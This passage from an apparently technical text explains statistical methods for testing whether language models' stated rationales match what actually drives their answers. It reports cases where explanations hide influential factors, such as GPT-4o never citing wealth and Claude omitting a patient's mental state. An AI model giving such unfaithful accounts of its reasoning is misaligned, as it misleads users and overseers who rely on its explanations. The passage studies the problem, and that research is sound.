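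The other fault is that an explanation can pass by mentioning everything. A model that repeats its whole input as the explanation never omits the inserted word, so it gets a perfect score. A loan rationale that listed every line of the application would also pass, though the applicant would learn nothing from it.

### Correlating influence with mention

Siegel and colleagues kept the insertions but changed the scoring. Their correlational counterfactual test (CCT) starts by recording the probability that the model gives each possible answer, before and after the insertion. The influence of the inserted word is the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities:

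$$\text{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y}|P(y) - Q(y)|$$

With only two possible answers, this is simply the change in the probability of either one. The permanent job in the loan table has an influence of 0.5, for example. The tester then checks whether the new explanation includes the inserted word, repeats the procedure for thousands of insertions, and calculates the correlation between influence and mention:

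$$\text{CCT} = \frac{\bar{T}_{\text{mentioned}} - \bar{T}_{\text{unmentioned}}}{s_T}\sqrt{m(1-m)}$$

Here $\bar{T}$ is the average influence of the words in each group, $s_T$ is the standard deviation of influence over all words, and $m$ is the share of words that the explanations mention. The score is positive if the explanations tend to mention the more influential words. Mentioning words at random gives an expected score of 0. If a model repeats its whole input every time, the score is undefined because there are no unmentioned words to compare.

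The two tests can rank the same explanations very differently. These are the results for Llama 2 70B when it explained its answers after giving them:

| Task | Answer-changing words omitted (insertion test) | Correlation (CCT) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Common-sense questions | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Which sentence defies common sense | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The explanations for common-sense questions scored best on the insertion test and worst on the correlation. They were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not the words mattered. The model's prompt included 20 human-written explanations to imitate, so some of this wordiness came from the human annotators.

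A follow-up paper, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), went back to yes-or-no influence but kept the correlation. The resulting score, the phi-CCT, accounted for 92% of the variation in the original CCT scores, whereas the insertion test accounted for 9%. So the second fault of the insertion test mattered far more than the first, at least for random words, most of which hardly move the answer. This may not hold for factors like income. Three of the five edits in the loan table shift the refusal rate by 10 to 30 points without changing the usual answer, and a yes-or-no measure would score all three as having no influence.

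### Short and long explanations

The follow-up covered 75 models from 13 families. Siegel and colleagues told the instruction-tuned models how long their explanations should be, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". Concise explanations from Qwen 2.5 72B got higher correlations than comprehensive ones, but this was largely an effect of how rarely the insertions mattered. If $p$ is the share of insertions that change the answer, their formula for the phi-CCT can be written as

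$$\text{phi-CCT} = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m(1-m)}}$$

TPR is now the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention, and FPR is the share of other words that they mention. An invented comparison shows what happens when $p$ changes:

| Invented example | Thorough explanations | Brief explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-changing words mentioned (TPR) | 80% | 40% |
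| Other words mentioned (FPR) | 20% | 2% |
| Correlation if 50% of insertions change the answer | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Correlation if 1.4% of insertions change the answer | 0.17 | 0.28 |

Thorough explanations score better in one case and brief ones in the other, even though each model writes the same kind of explanation in both. The 1.4% is a real figure, measured for Qwen 2.5 72B on the task of identifying the sentence that defies common sense. When so few words matter, nearly all the words an explanation could mention are irrelevant, and a wordy model is penalized for each one it includes.

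Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed another score, F-AUROC. They plot TPR against FPR for each length instruction and measure the area under the curve, which is 0.5 if mention is unrelated to influence and 1 if the two match perfectly. The score doesn't depend on how many insertions change the answer. Larger models scored higher within each family, and models more accurate at the tasks also tended to score higher.

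They caution that on common-sense tasks, the reason that sounds best to people is often also the best way to get the right answer, so a capable model could give true reasons just by giving sensible ones. This would not work when the model's real reason is one that people would disapprove of.

Using such scores as training targets is also risky. Siegel and colleagues warned that a model optimized for their scores might learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs in its explanations, because those are the only words the test inserts. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) later used a stand-in for the phi-CCT as a training target, rewarding a model when its explanation mentions an inserted factor if and only if the factor changed the decision.

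### Whole concepts instead of single words

People who read a loan rationale care about income and contract work, not about stray adjectives. The method of Matton and colleagues measures influence at that level. It uses an auxiliary model, GPT-4o, for most of the work:

1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages and genders, and assigns each to a broader category.
2. It writes new versions of the question, each of which removes one concept or replaces its value. For questions about two people, a replacement usually swaps their details.
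3. The target model answers every version 50 times, with an explanation each time.
4. The tester calculates each concept's causal effect from the change in the answers.
5. GPT-4o reads the explanations of the original question and judges which concepts each one presents as an influence. The share that present a concept this way is its explanation-implied effect.
6. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two effects across the concepts in the question.

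The causal effect of a concept $C$ in question $x$ is an average over its alternative values $c'$:

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|}\sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}'} D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

$P(Y \mid x)$ is the distribution of the model's answers to the original question, $x_{c \to c'}$ is the edited question, and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

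$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

In the example of the two nursing candidates, swapping their genders raised how often GPT-3.5 chose the first candidate from 26% to 70%. The divergence is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. GPT-3.5's explanations of its answers to the original question cited traits and skills 85% of the time, age 62%, and gender never. So gender has a clear causal effect but an explanation-implied effect of zero.

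Divergence gives extra weight to large shifts. In the loan example, doubling the income has 1.4 times the effect of a permanent job when measured in percentage points (70 against 50), but 1.8 times when measured by divergence (1.36 against 0.75). The choice of measure can therefore change the correlation even when the answers stay the same.

Fifty answers give a noisy estimate of each effect, and a question typically has fewer than ten concepts. Matton and colleagues therefore pool information across questions with two Bayesian hierarchical models. The first assumes that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size. If gender strongly affects some answers, a strong effect becomes more probable in other questions too, though not necessarily in the same direction. The second puts causal effects and mention rates on a common scale within each question, so that the correlation becomes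 the slope of a line. It assumes that the slopes for different questions cluster around a shared average, and this average is the dataset's score. Pooling makes the estimates less noisy, but it also pulls the estimates for an unusual question toward those for the rest.

### Results on social bias and medical questions

Matton and colleagues used 30 questions designed to bring out social bias and 30 medical exam questions about a described patient. The ranges in brackets are 90% credible intervals, which have a 90% chance of containing the true score if the statistical model's assumptions hold.

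| Model | Social bias | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 (0.49 to 1.00) | not tested |

The smaller or older models scored highest, the reverse of what Siegel and colleagues found in 2025. The intervals overlap so much that the order could be due to chance. If the order is real, the tasks may explain it, since the social bias questions can lead models to be influenced by things they don't mention.

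In one of these questions, a rich man and a low-income man volunteer for a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements, the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to decide who is incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that this couldn't be determined. Its explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had a causal effect of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the question no longer mentioned wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who asked for help. Matton and colleagues infer that safety training makes the model avoid choosing when social identities are mentioned, and that its explanations conceal this.

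GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question, while GPT-4o scored −0.34. But GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to pick the man asking for help when he was the rich one, and its explanations left that out too. Matton and colleagues note that, despite GPT-3.5's better score, hiding a social bias may do more harm than hiding a safety measure.

In one medical question, a young woman with anorexia collapses and refuses food and fluids. Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually recommended cognitive-behavioral therapy, but when the question no longer stated that she was alert and oriented, the model switched to in-patient psychiatric care. Her mental state had the largest effect of any concept on the model's answers (0.32), yet its explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had a much smaller effect (0.07).

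The same question shows how the method can make an accurate explanation look false. Removing the word "anorexic" had almost no effect on any of the three models, although their explanations always cited the eating disorder. A model could still infer the disorder from the refused meals and the patient's belief that she was fat, so the explanations may have been accurate.

### Does a more frequent reason claim more?

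Matton and colleagues use how often a model's explanations mention a factor as the measure of how important those explanations imply it is. This works well at the extremes. If a hundred explanations cite traits 85 times and gender never, they clearly imply that traits matter more. Between the extremes, how often a factor is mentioned can differ from its implied importance.

Suppose the loan model always wrote, "I declined mainly because of her income, and to a small extent because of her contract." Both factors would have a mention rate of 100%, even though the model said income mattered more. In the anorexia question, Claude cited the eating disorder, the vital signs and the patient's view of her weight in every explanation, so the mention rates can't show which it claimed was most important.

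The opposite can also happen. If income were the decisive reason in half of the loan model's rationales and contract work in the other half, each factor would have a rate of 50%, even though no single rationale presents income as half the reason. The rate also depends on how randomly the model picks its words. With randomness turned off, the model would normally give the same rationale every time, so every rate would be 0% or 100%.

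An applicant sees only one rationale, so she never learns how often other rationales would have cited her income. She has to judge how much each factor mattered from words such as "mainly", "partly" and "also", and from what the rationale leaves out. To test whether she was misled, a tester should have the reader rank the factors by importance based on those words, then compare that ranking with the order of the factors' effects on the decision. Mention rates are better suited to finding factors that regularly affect a model's decisions but are missing from its rationales.

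*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tests models on hiring, university admissions and loan approvals, and reports an effect size for each factor that significantly changes decisions without appearing in the chain of thought. It excludes factors that the model mentions, so it can't detect when a rationale presents a major factor as a minor one.

### What a correlation leaves out

A correlation shows whether mention rates rise and fall with the factors' effects, but it ignores the overall size of both. If three factors shift the answer by 70, 50 and 20 points and a model cites them at rates of 90%, 70% and 40%, the correlation is a perfect 1. It is still 1 if the effects are only 7, 5 and 2 points, though the rationales then greatly overstate all three factors. It is also 1 if the effects are the original 70, 50 and 20 points and the mention rates are 28%, 20% and 8%, though the rationales then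 understate them.

This problem occurs in the published results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations for these two questions cited only what the people were doing:

| Question | Causal effect of what the people were doing | Effects of the other concepts | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stayed in the car? | 2.85 | 0.02 to 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Who is productive, the wheelchair user or the jogger? | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.82 |

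In the first question, one person stayed in the driver's seat, so the cited concept determined the answer. In the second, no edit visibly changed Claude's answers, and the gap between 0.03 and 0.02 is probably noise. Putting the effects on a common scale within each question made this tiny gap count like a large one. A tester can avoid crediting noise by reporting the size of the largest effect beside each score and leaving out questions on which no factor changed the answer.

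*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) separates the two directions of error, which a single correlation can't do. It calls a concept hidden if its effect is much higher than its mention rate, and unsound if its mention rate is much higher than its effect. Qwen3.5-27B had 12 hidden concepts and 25 unsound ones. Because both quantities are again relative to the other concepts in the same question, this method would also miss a rationale that overstated every concept equally.

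Divergence and total variation distance also lose the direction of an effect, because they are never negative. If the loan model wrote that a permanent job would count against the applicant, it would get credit for citing an influential factor, even though the job makes approval more likely.

The score is also unstable when there are only a few factors. For Claude's answers about the patient with anorexia, it was −0.27, with a credible interval from −0.75 to 0.22, so even its sign is uncertain. The score is even less stable in the loan example, which has only three factors. The table shows the correlation between each factor's effect in percentage points and whether the rationale mentions it (1 or 0), for different choices of the size of the raise and of whether "low for the amount" counts as mentioning the loan amount. The tester makes both choices.

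| | Income raised to 64,000 | Income raised to 48,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Only income counts as mentioned | 0.80 | −0.19 |
| Income and loan amount count as mentioned | −0.11 | −0.94 |

The same sentence and the same set of counts produce scores from 0.80 to −0.94. Part of this range comes from who or what decides that a factor was mentioned, and the rest from the size of the raise.

### Comparing edits to different factors

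The loan table supports "mainly" if the tester compares a permanent job (50 points) with doubling the income (70 points), but not if the tester compares it with raising the income to 48,000 (30 points). Contract work has one obvious alternative, but income can be raised by any amount, so the tester can make either factor appear to matter more by choosing the size of the raise.

Matton and colleagues ran into this problem with medical questions. They doubted they could judge whether changing a measure of heart function from 30 to 35 was meaningful, so they removed concepts instead of changing their values. Removal treats all factors alike, but it fails when the model can infer the missing fact, as it could with the eating disorder. It would also work poorly for the loan, because a model might decline an application with no stated income simply for being incomplete.

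Another option is to change each factor by an amount that is typical of the bank's applicants. At a bank where the middle half of applicants' incomes ran from 32,000 to 48,000, we would use the smaller raise, and contract work would matter more than income. At a bank where the range was 32,000 to 64,000, income would matter more. "Mainly" would then be false at the first bank and true at the second, even though both use the same model. This is reasonable if the claim is about what separates applicants from one another. For the applicant herself, it would be more useful to compare changes that take her about the same effort.

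The tester also has to decide whether changing one factor should change others. Matton and colleagues hold everything else fixed, because they expect an explanation to mention the factors that directly influenced the answer. *LIBERTy* (2026) instead uses a causal model to carry each change through to the factors that depend on it. If permanent jobs tend to pay more, switching the applicant to a permanent job would then also raise their income, and the effect would probably be larger than 50 points. That figure would be more useful to someone about to change jobs, but it would no longer separate the effect of contract work from the effect of income.

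The way the application presents a factor can also affect how much a model relies on it. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) found that three of four models relied more on the same category information when it appeared as an ordered scale than as arbitrary labels. Income is a number and contract type is a label, so some of the difference between their effects could come from the form's layout. The tester should keep the bank's layout.

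The tester can work out which raise has the same effect as the permanent job, instead of picking one raise. The refusal rate is 60% at an income of 48,000 and 20% at 64,000. Assuming a straight line between those points, it reaches 40%, the rate with a permanent job, at about 56,000. Income therefore outweighs contract work only for raises of more than about 24,000, or 75% of the applicant's current income. Few people would consider that an ordinary change, so "mainly" is hard to defend on these figures. With 30 runs per application, the tester must still check whether effects of 70 and 50 points differ reliably.

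## Sampling noise, thresholds and statistical power

The loan model refused the applicant in 12 of 30 runs when she had a permanent job and in 6 of 30 when her income was doubled to 64,000. In these runs, doubling her income lowered the refusal rate by 70 percentage points, compared with 50 for the permanent job. But another 30 runs of each version would give somewhat different counts, and a gap of six refusals could be due to chance.

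### One answer per input

Chance is most misleading when a tester runs each version only once. Suppose an edit does nothing, such as correcting a typo in the applicant's address, and the model declines 90% of the time both before and after. The two runs will still produce one refusal and one approval, in either order, with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. Nearly one in five edits that do nothing would therefore appear to change the decision. If the model declined half the time, one in two would.

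Single runs also miss real effects. If a permanent job lowers the refusal rate from 90% to 40%, one run of each version will show a refusal turning into an approval only 54% of the time. Both answers will be the same 42% of the time, and in the other 4% of cases the permanent job will seem to have hurt the applicant.

One response per input can still be enough to estimate an average over many inputs. *Biases in the Blind Spot* used one response to each version of up to 2,500 loan applications. If an edit has no effect, chance turns refusals into approvals about as often as the reverse, so these changes largely cancel out in the average, though not for a single applicant.

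### Why temperature zero doesn't help

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token (a word or part of a word). At temperature zero, the model is supposed to pick the most probable token every time. If the loan model answered with a single word, this would turn any refusal rate above 50% into 100% and any rate below 50% into 0%.

| Edit (invented data) | Effect in the original test | Effect at temperature zero |
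|---|---|---|
| Income 38,000 | −10 points | 0 |
| Income 48,000 | −30 points | 0 |
| Income 64,000 | −70 points | −100 points |
| Loan 10,000 | −20 points | 0 |
| Permanent job | −50 points | −100 points |

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random variation, along with most of the information about how much each factor matters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behavior and can bias its average score. In one example, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly from question to question between one third and 1. Its average score is 67% at normal temperature and 75% at zero. If the bank runs its model at temperature zero, the tester should use that setting. Otherwise, the tester should sample repeatedly, or read the probability of "decline" directly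 if the model reports it and doesn't write out its reasoning first.

Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers either. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on a Qwen3 model at temperature zero, which produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly changes the result, and that order depended on how many other requests the server was handling. When the researchers kept the order the same regardless of load, all 1,000 texts were identical.

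These small numerical differences matter most when the model is undecided. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities over repeated runs of four small models. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, attributes the remaining variation at temperature zero to the few items on which a model is almost evenly split between two options. The applications most useful for measuring an effect are often ones on which the model is undecided. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that, in models that reason at length, a rounding difference in an early token can also lead to a different chain of thought.

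Many current models don't let users set the temperature to zero. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (2026), Suzuki tested whether seven commercial models, each used through two services, gave consistent verdicts on whether documents about blood glucose meters met a given requirement. Suzuki sent each of 70 requests five times a day on two days. Eight of the 14 combinations of model and service rejected temperature zero, and four more accepted it but ignored it, according to Google's documentation. Twelve of the 14 changed their verdict on at least one request. GPT-6 Luna on Microsoft's Azure changed its verdict on 18 of the 70 requests within one day. Claude Haiku 4.5, which did run at temperature zero, changed 4 through Anthropic's own service and none through Amazon's. Suzuki works for a company that built a reproducible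 alternative, but *Specification Before Generation* (2026) also reports that two of five vendors did not accept temperature zero for the models it used.

Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts did not change within a day, but one or two, depending on the service, were different on the second day. A tester who ran the original loan application on Monday and the edited one on Tuesday could mistake such a change for an effect of the edit. Running all versions on the same day in random order is safer.

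### What 30 runs can show

A 95% interval shows how far chance could have moved a result. If testers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value. For the difference between two refusal rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured over $n$ runs, the usual formula is

$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

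At an income of 38,000, the drop is 10 points, plus or minus 18.

| Comparison (invented data) | Difference in refusals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original and income 38,000 | 10 points | −8 to 28 |
| Original and income 48,000 | 30 points | 9 to 51 |
| Original and income 64,000 | 70 points | 52 to 88 |
| Original and loan 10,000 | 20 points | 0 to 40 |
| Original and permanent job | 50 points | 29 to 71 |
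| Permanent job and income 64,000 | 20 points | −3 to 43 |
| Income 48,000 and permanent job | 20 points | −5 to 45 |

The last two rows compare edited versions directly, because both effects use the same 30 runs of the original, which cancel out when one effect is subtracted from the other. Both intervals include zero, so we can't tell from these data whether income was the main reason.

The interval for the smaller loan barely excludes zero, starting at 0.4 points before rounding. But the formula is unreliable for small samples, especially when rates are near 0% or 100%. *Biases in the Blind Spot* uses the Agresti–Caffo method, which first adds one imaginary refusal and one imaginary approval to each group. With this method, the loan's interval is −1 to 38 points, which includes zero. When the conclusion depends on the choice of formula, the tester needs more runs.

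### How many runs are enough

Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. To have 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about this many runs of each version:

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

| True refusal rates | Runs per version for 80% power | Power with 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 40% | about 10 | over 99% |
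| 90% and 60% | about 30 | 82% |
| 40% and 20% | about 80 | 41% |
| 90% and 80% | about 200 | 19% |

Thirty runs were therefore plenty to show that a permanent job matters, but too few to compare its effect with that of doubling the income. If the rates of 40% and 20% stayed the same over 80 runs each, the difference would be 20 points plus or minus 14, and the tester could conclude that doubling the income mattered more.

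The tester should choose the number of runs beforehand, because someone who keeps adding runs until the interval excludes zero will eventually appear to find an effect for many edits that have none.

### CHIVE and the gap between true and false

Two hundred runs per version is expensive when a tester has thousands of edits to check. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, use 30 and discard the unclear results. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for odd behavior in a model's responses, mostly to real users' prompts, and tries to find the cause. It has four steps:

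1. Sample. The target model responds 30 times to each of several thousand prompts.
2. Screen. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognizing the behavior in a single response.
3. Investigate. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and collects 30 new responses to each version. Another model answers the yes-or-no question for every response.
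4. Verify. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11 when given 10 and 2. Gemma claimed the range was 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the error occurred in 1 of 30. This drop of 83 percentage points, plus or minus 14, is too large to be due to chance. The agent concluded that the names had misled Gemma.

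Karvonen and colleagues don't treat the agent's explanations as established, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Instead, they turn individual experiments into claims that a particular edit changes the rate of the behavior by at least 30 points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They leave out everything in between. The loan edits would fall into these bands:

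| Edit (invented data) | Measured change | Label under CHIVE's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Income 38,000 | 10 points | False |
| Loan 10,000 | 20 points | Left out |
| Income 48,000 | 30 points | Left out |
| Permanent job | 50 points | True |
| Income 64,000 | 70 points | True |

The gap between the 15-point and 50-point thresholds protects the labels from noise. Suppose a behavior occurs half the time and an edit has no effect on it. With 30 responses to each version, the measured rates will differ by more than 15 points in about a quarter of comparisons, but by 50 or more in only about one in 7,400. The tester will therefore lose some usable edits to noise, but noise will almost never cause an edit with no effect to be labeled as having one.

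The gap also helps with edits whose real effect is close to 30 points. If raising the income to 48,000 truly lowers refusals from 90% to 60%, a single cutoff at 30 points would label the claim true or false almost at random. CHIVE's rule would leave the claim out about 88% of the time, label it true about 4% of the time, and label it false about 8% of the time.

The rule drops middling effects from the test. It excludes two of the five loan edits, including the raise to 48,000, which is the more realistic of the two larger raises. Someone who predicts the remaining results correctly has shown only that they can tell very large effects from small ones. The labels also can't test "mainly", because a permanent job and a doubled income are both labeled "true". Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule also excludes some less frequent behavior. If a behavior occurs in 30% of responses,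 an edit that eliminates it lowers the rate by only 30 points.

CHIVE's baseline is also biased upward, because it comes from the same 30 responses that the screening model read when it chose the behavior. A behavior that was unusually common in those responses by chance was more likely to meet the 30% minimum, so its rate would tend to fall in the next batch even without an edit. The 50-point threshold makes this unlikely to create many false labels, but measuring the baseline on 30 fresh responses to the original prompt would remove the bias.

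Karvonen and colleagues then apply three filters, each using a language model as a judge:

- Concreteness. The judge scores each proposed cause from 1 to 4, and only claims scoring at least 3 remain. This removes vague causes, such as a certain mix of story elements leading the model to pick a particular character name.
- Reproducibility. An agent carries out the described edit again, for example "change the athlete to a musician", and checks that the result holds. About 90% of claims pass.
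- One change at a time. The judge removes edits that altered several things at once. About 90% pass this as well.

For Gemma 3 27B, the filters cut 4,433 claims to 1,294. Most of the loss came at the first filtering step, which also balanced the numbers of true and false claims. The reproducibility filter helps statistically because an effect that crossed the threshold by luck will often fail to do so again. But the filters also favor behavior with a clear, simple cause. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a summary of the same project, describes most of the behavior CHIVE found as fairly simple. Vague rationales often concern decisions with several interacting causes, which a test filtered this way would tend to leave out.

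### No effect and no detected effect

The interval for an income of 38,000 runs from −8 to 28 points. It includes zero, so the tester hasn't detected an effect, but it also includes 28, so the tester hasn't ruled out a substantial one. CHIVE's rule would label the claim about this edit false, but that label means only that the measured change was small.

In the main tables of *Biases in the Blind Spot*, "n.s." marks both factors that were tested with no effect detected and factors that were not tested for that model. A test can also miss an effect that another run detects. In five runs of the loan task with Gemma 3 12B, the researchers detected a gender bias every time but a preference for proficient English only four times.

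To show that an edit makes little difference, the tester needs an equivalence test. The tester chooses a margin, such as 15 points, below which an effect is too small to matter. The edit passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the effect lies between −15 and 15. The convention is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level. For the income of 38,000, the interval is −5 to 25, so the edit fails. The interval also includes 0, so the tester hasn't shown that the raise matters either.

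Establishing equivalence takes many runs. If the refusal rate is 90% and an edit has no effect on it, the tester needs about 70 runs of each version for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within a 15-point margin. A 10-point margin requires about 155 runs of each version, and a 5-point margin about 620.

Some readings of the loan rationale need this kind of test because they predict that an edit will change nothing. Examples are that only the ratio of loan to income mattered and that contract work had no influence. If a tester accepts such a claim whenever no significant difference appears, collecting less data makes the claim more likely to pass. With 30 runs of each version, a real change from 90% to 80% would go undetected about four times in five.

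Karvonen and colleagues' main conclusion was that none of the three tools they tested for reading a model's internal activations helped another model predict the results of CHIVE's edits. In one set of checks, the tools changed the predictor's score by between −0.012 and +0.004, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and every 95% interval included zero. These estimates are close enough to zero to make the conclusion plausible. But to rule out a useful improvement, one would have to decide how large a gain would be useful and check that the upper ends of the intervals fall below it.

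### Many comparisons

A tester looking for factors that a rationale omitted may have to try dozens of them. If 20 factors have no effect and the tester checks each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, assuming the checks are independent. Single runs make false alarms even more likely. Suppose a tester inserts 20 irrelevant words into the loan application, one at a time, and runs the original and each altered version once. If the model declines 90% of the time regardless of the inserted word, at least one altered version will get a different answer from the original in 89% of such tests.

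The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For the five loan edits, each test would use 1% instead of 5%. The interval for an income of 48,000 would widen to between 3 and 57 points, which still excludes zero. The interval for the smaller loan would run from −6 to 46, so the effect would no longer be significant even with the simple formula. A tester who decides beforehand to make only one comparison, such as doubled income against a permanent job, doesn't need the correction.

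*Biases in the Blind Spot* typically tested between 30 and 190 factors per model, so each factor had to pass at a level between 0.0003 and 0.0016. The researchers wrote two versions of each application, one that emphasized a factor and one that removed or reversed it, and used McNemar's test to compare the decisions. This test ignores pairs in which both versions got the same decision. If a factor has no effect, the remaining pairs should split about evenly between those where it helped and those where it hurt. With $b$ pairs of one kind and $c$ of the other, the statistic is

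$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If a factor helped 70 applicants and hurt 30, the value would be 16.

Testing at the 0.1% level instead of the 5% level makes small effects harder to detect. If decisions differ in 20% of 1,600 pairs, the smallest effect the test would detect 80% of the time rises from 3.1 to 4.6 percentage points.

The researchers also checked the results as they came in so they could stop early and save money. Repeated checks make false alarms more likely, so they used the O'Brien–Fleming rule, which requires much stronger evidence in early checks. If the final significance threshold were 5%, the threshold halfway through would be about 0.6%. They also dropped a factor if its chance of reaching significance fell below 1%. Together, these rules cut the cost by about a third.

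The published intervals are too wide. Of the 52 biases the researchers detected, only 35 have a 95% interval that excludes zero, although all 52 had passed a much stricter test. This is probably because the Agresti–Caffo method ignores the pairing and treats the two versions as separate groups of applicants. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 6.0 percentage points more often when the application gave a minority ethnicity. The published interval is 2.7 to 9.3 points, but one that used the pairing would be roughly 4.4 to 7.6, based on the reported McNemar result. Miller recommends analyzing paired differences for this reason.

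The researchers also suggest reading their effect sizes as lower bounds, because their strict rules screen out borderline cases. This is reasonable for the number of biases, since the rules probably missed some, but doubtful for their sizes. When only large estimates pass a test, the ones that pass are more likely to be overestimates, especially if the test stopped early. A fresh sample for each detected factor would give a fairer estimate of its effect.

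### Many answers from few applicants

More runs of one application say more about that applicant, but little about anyone else. Suppose the bank wants to know the average refusal rate for contract workers and can afford 300 answers. It could run 300 applications once each, or 10 applications 30 times each. Miller's formula for the variance of the average is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\text{Var}(x) + \text{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{n}$$

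Here $n$ is the number of applications, $K$ is the number of runs per application, $\text{Var}(x)$ measures how much the refusal rate differs between applications, and $\text{E}[\sigma^2]$ is the average random variation between runs of the same application. If refusal rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, $\text{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and $\text{E}[\sigma^2]$ is 1/6. The 95% interval is then plus or minus 6 percentage points with 300 applications and plus or minus 18 with 10.

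Pooling all 300 answers and treating them as independent would give a margin of about 6 points in both cases. That margin is correct for the 300 applicants but far too narrow for the 10, because repeated answers about one applicant aren't separate evidence about contract workers in general.

The same error arises when several questions come from one source. Miller's example is reading tests that ask many questions about each passage. On one such test, DROP, treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, while accounting for the shared passages gave 1.34. Tests of rationales often have this structure. Chen and colleagues tested each explanation with ten questions, and if an explanation is misleading, several of its ten predictions are likely to fail together. If the correlation between results for the same explanation were 0.3, 1,000 questions about 100 explanations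 would give only as much information as 270 independent ones.

Clustered standard errors correct for this by treating each explanation, passage or applicant as the unit that varies independently. The hierarchical model that Matton and colleagues used also accounts for this grouping.

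## Asking for rationales in a testable format

When a target model gives its rationale in ordinary prose, someone else has to decide what the rationale claims. A tester can avoid some of this work by asking the model to state its reason in a format that includes a prediction. The model then specifies the prediction's numbers and scope, and the tester can check the model's behavior against them.

### The loan rationale as a form

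Suppose the bank gives the loan model a form with six fields. The entries below are invented.

| Field | The loan model's entry | What the entry settles | What the tester still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | Income, with nothing else changed | Whether "low for the amount" is about a ratio | Whether factors missing from the form had no influence |
| Direction | A higher income makes approval more likely | Whether income counted for or against her | Whether every raise has to help, or only large ones |
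| Size of change | From 32,000 to at least 48,000 | What counts as "a higher income" | How far above 48,000 to test |
| Input class | This applicant | Whether the reason covers other people | Which of her possible incomes to test |
| Probability | At least 70% approval at each such income | What "probably" means | How many runs to use and how large a miss to allow |
| Exceptions | None | Whether a defender can call a refusal a special case | Whether one failure is enough to reject the claim |

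The form predicts at least 70% approval at an income of 48,000, but the model approved only 12 of 30 applications at that income. If the true rate were 70%, a result that low would occur less than once in a thousand tests, so the claim is false. The original sentence could have been interpreted to fit the same result, because nobody had defined "higher" and "probably".

The form made the model's reason testable by changing how the model stated it, but did not make the reason more accurate, because accuracy depends on what the model does. The applicant may even be worse off with the form, since the original sentence was vague but right that a higher income would help. If she trusts the form and finds a job that pays 48,000, she will probably be turned down again.

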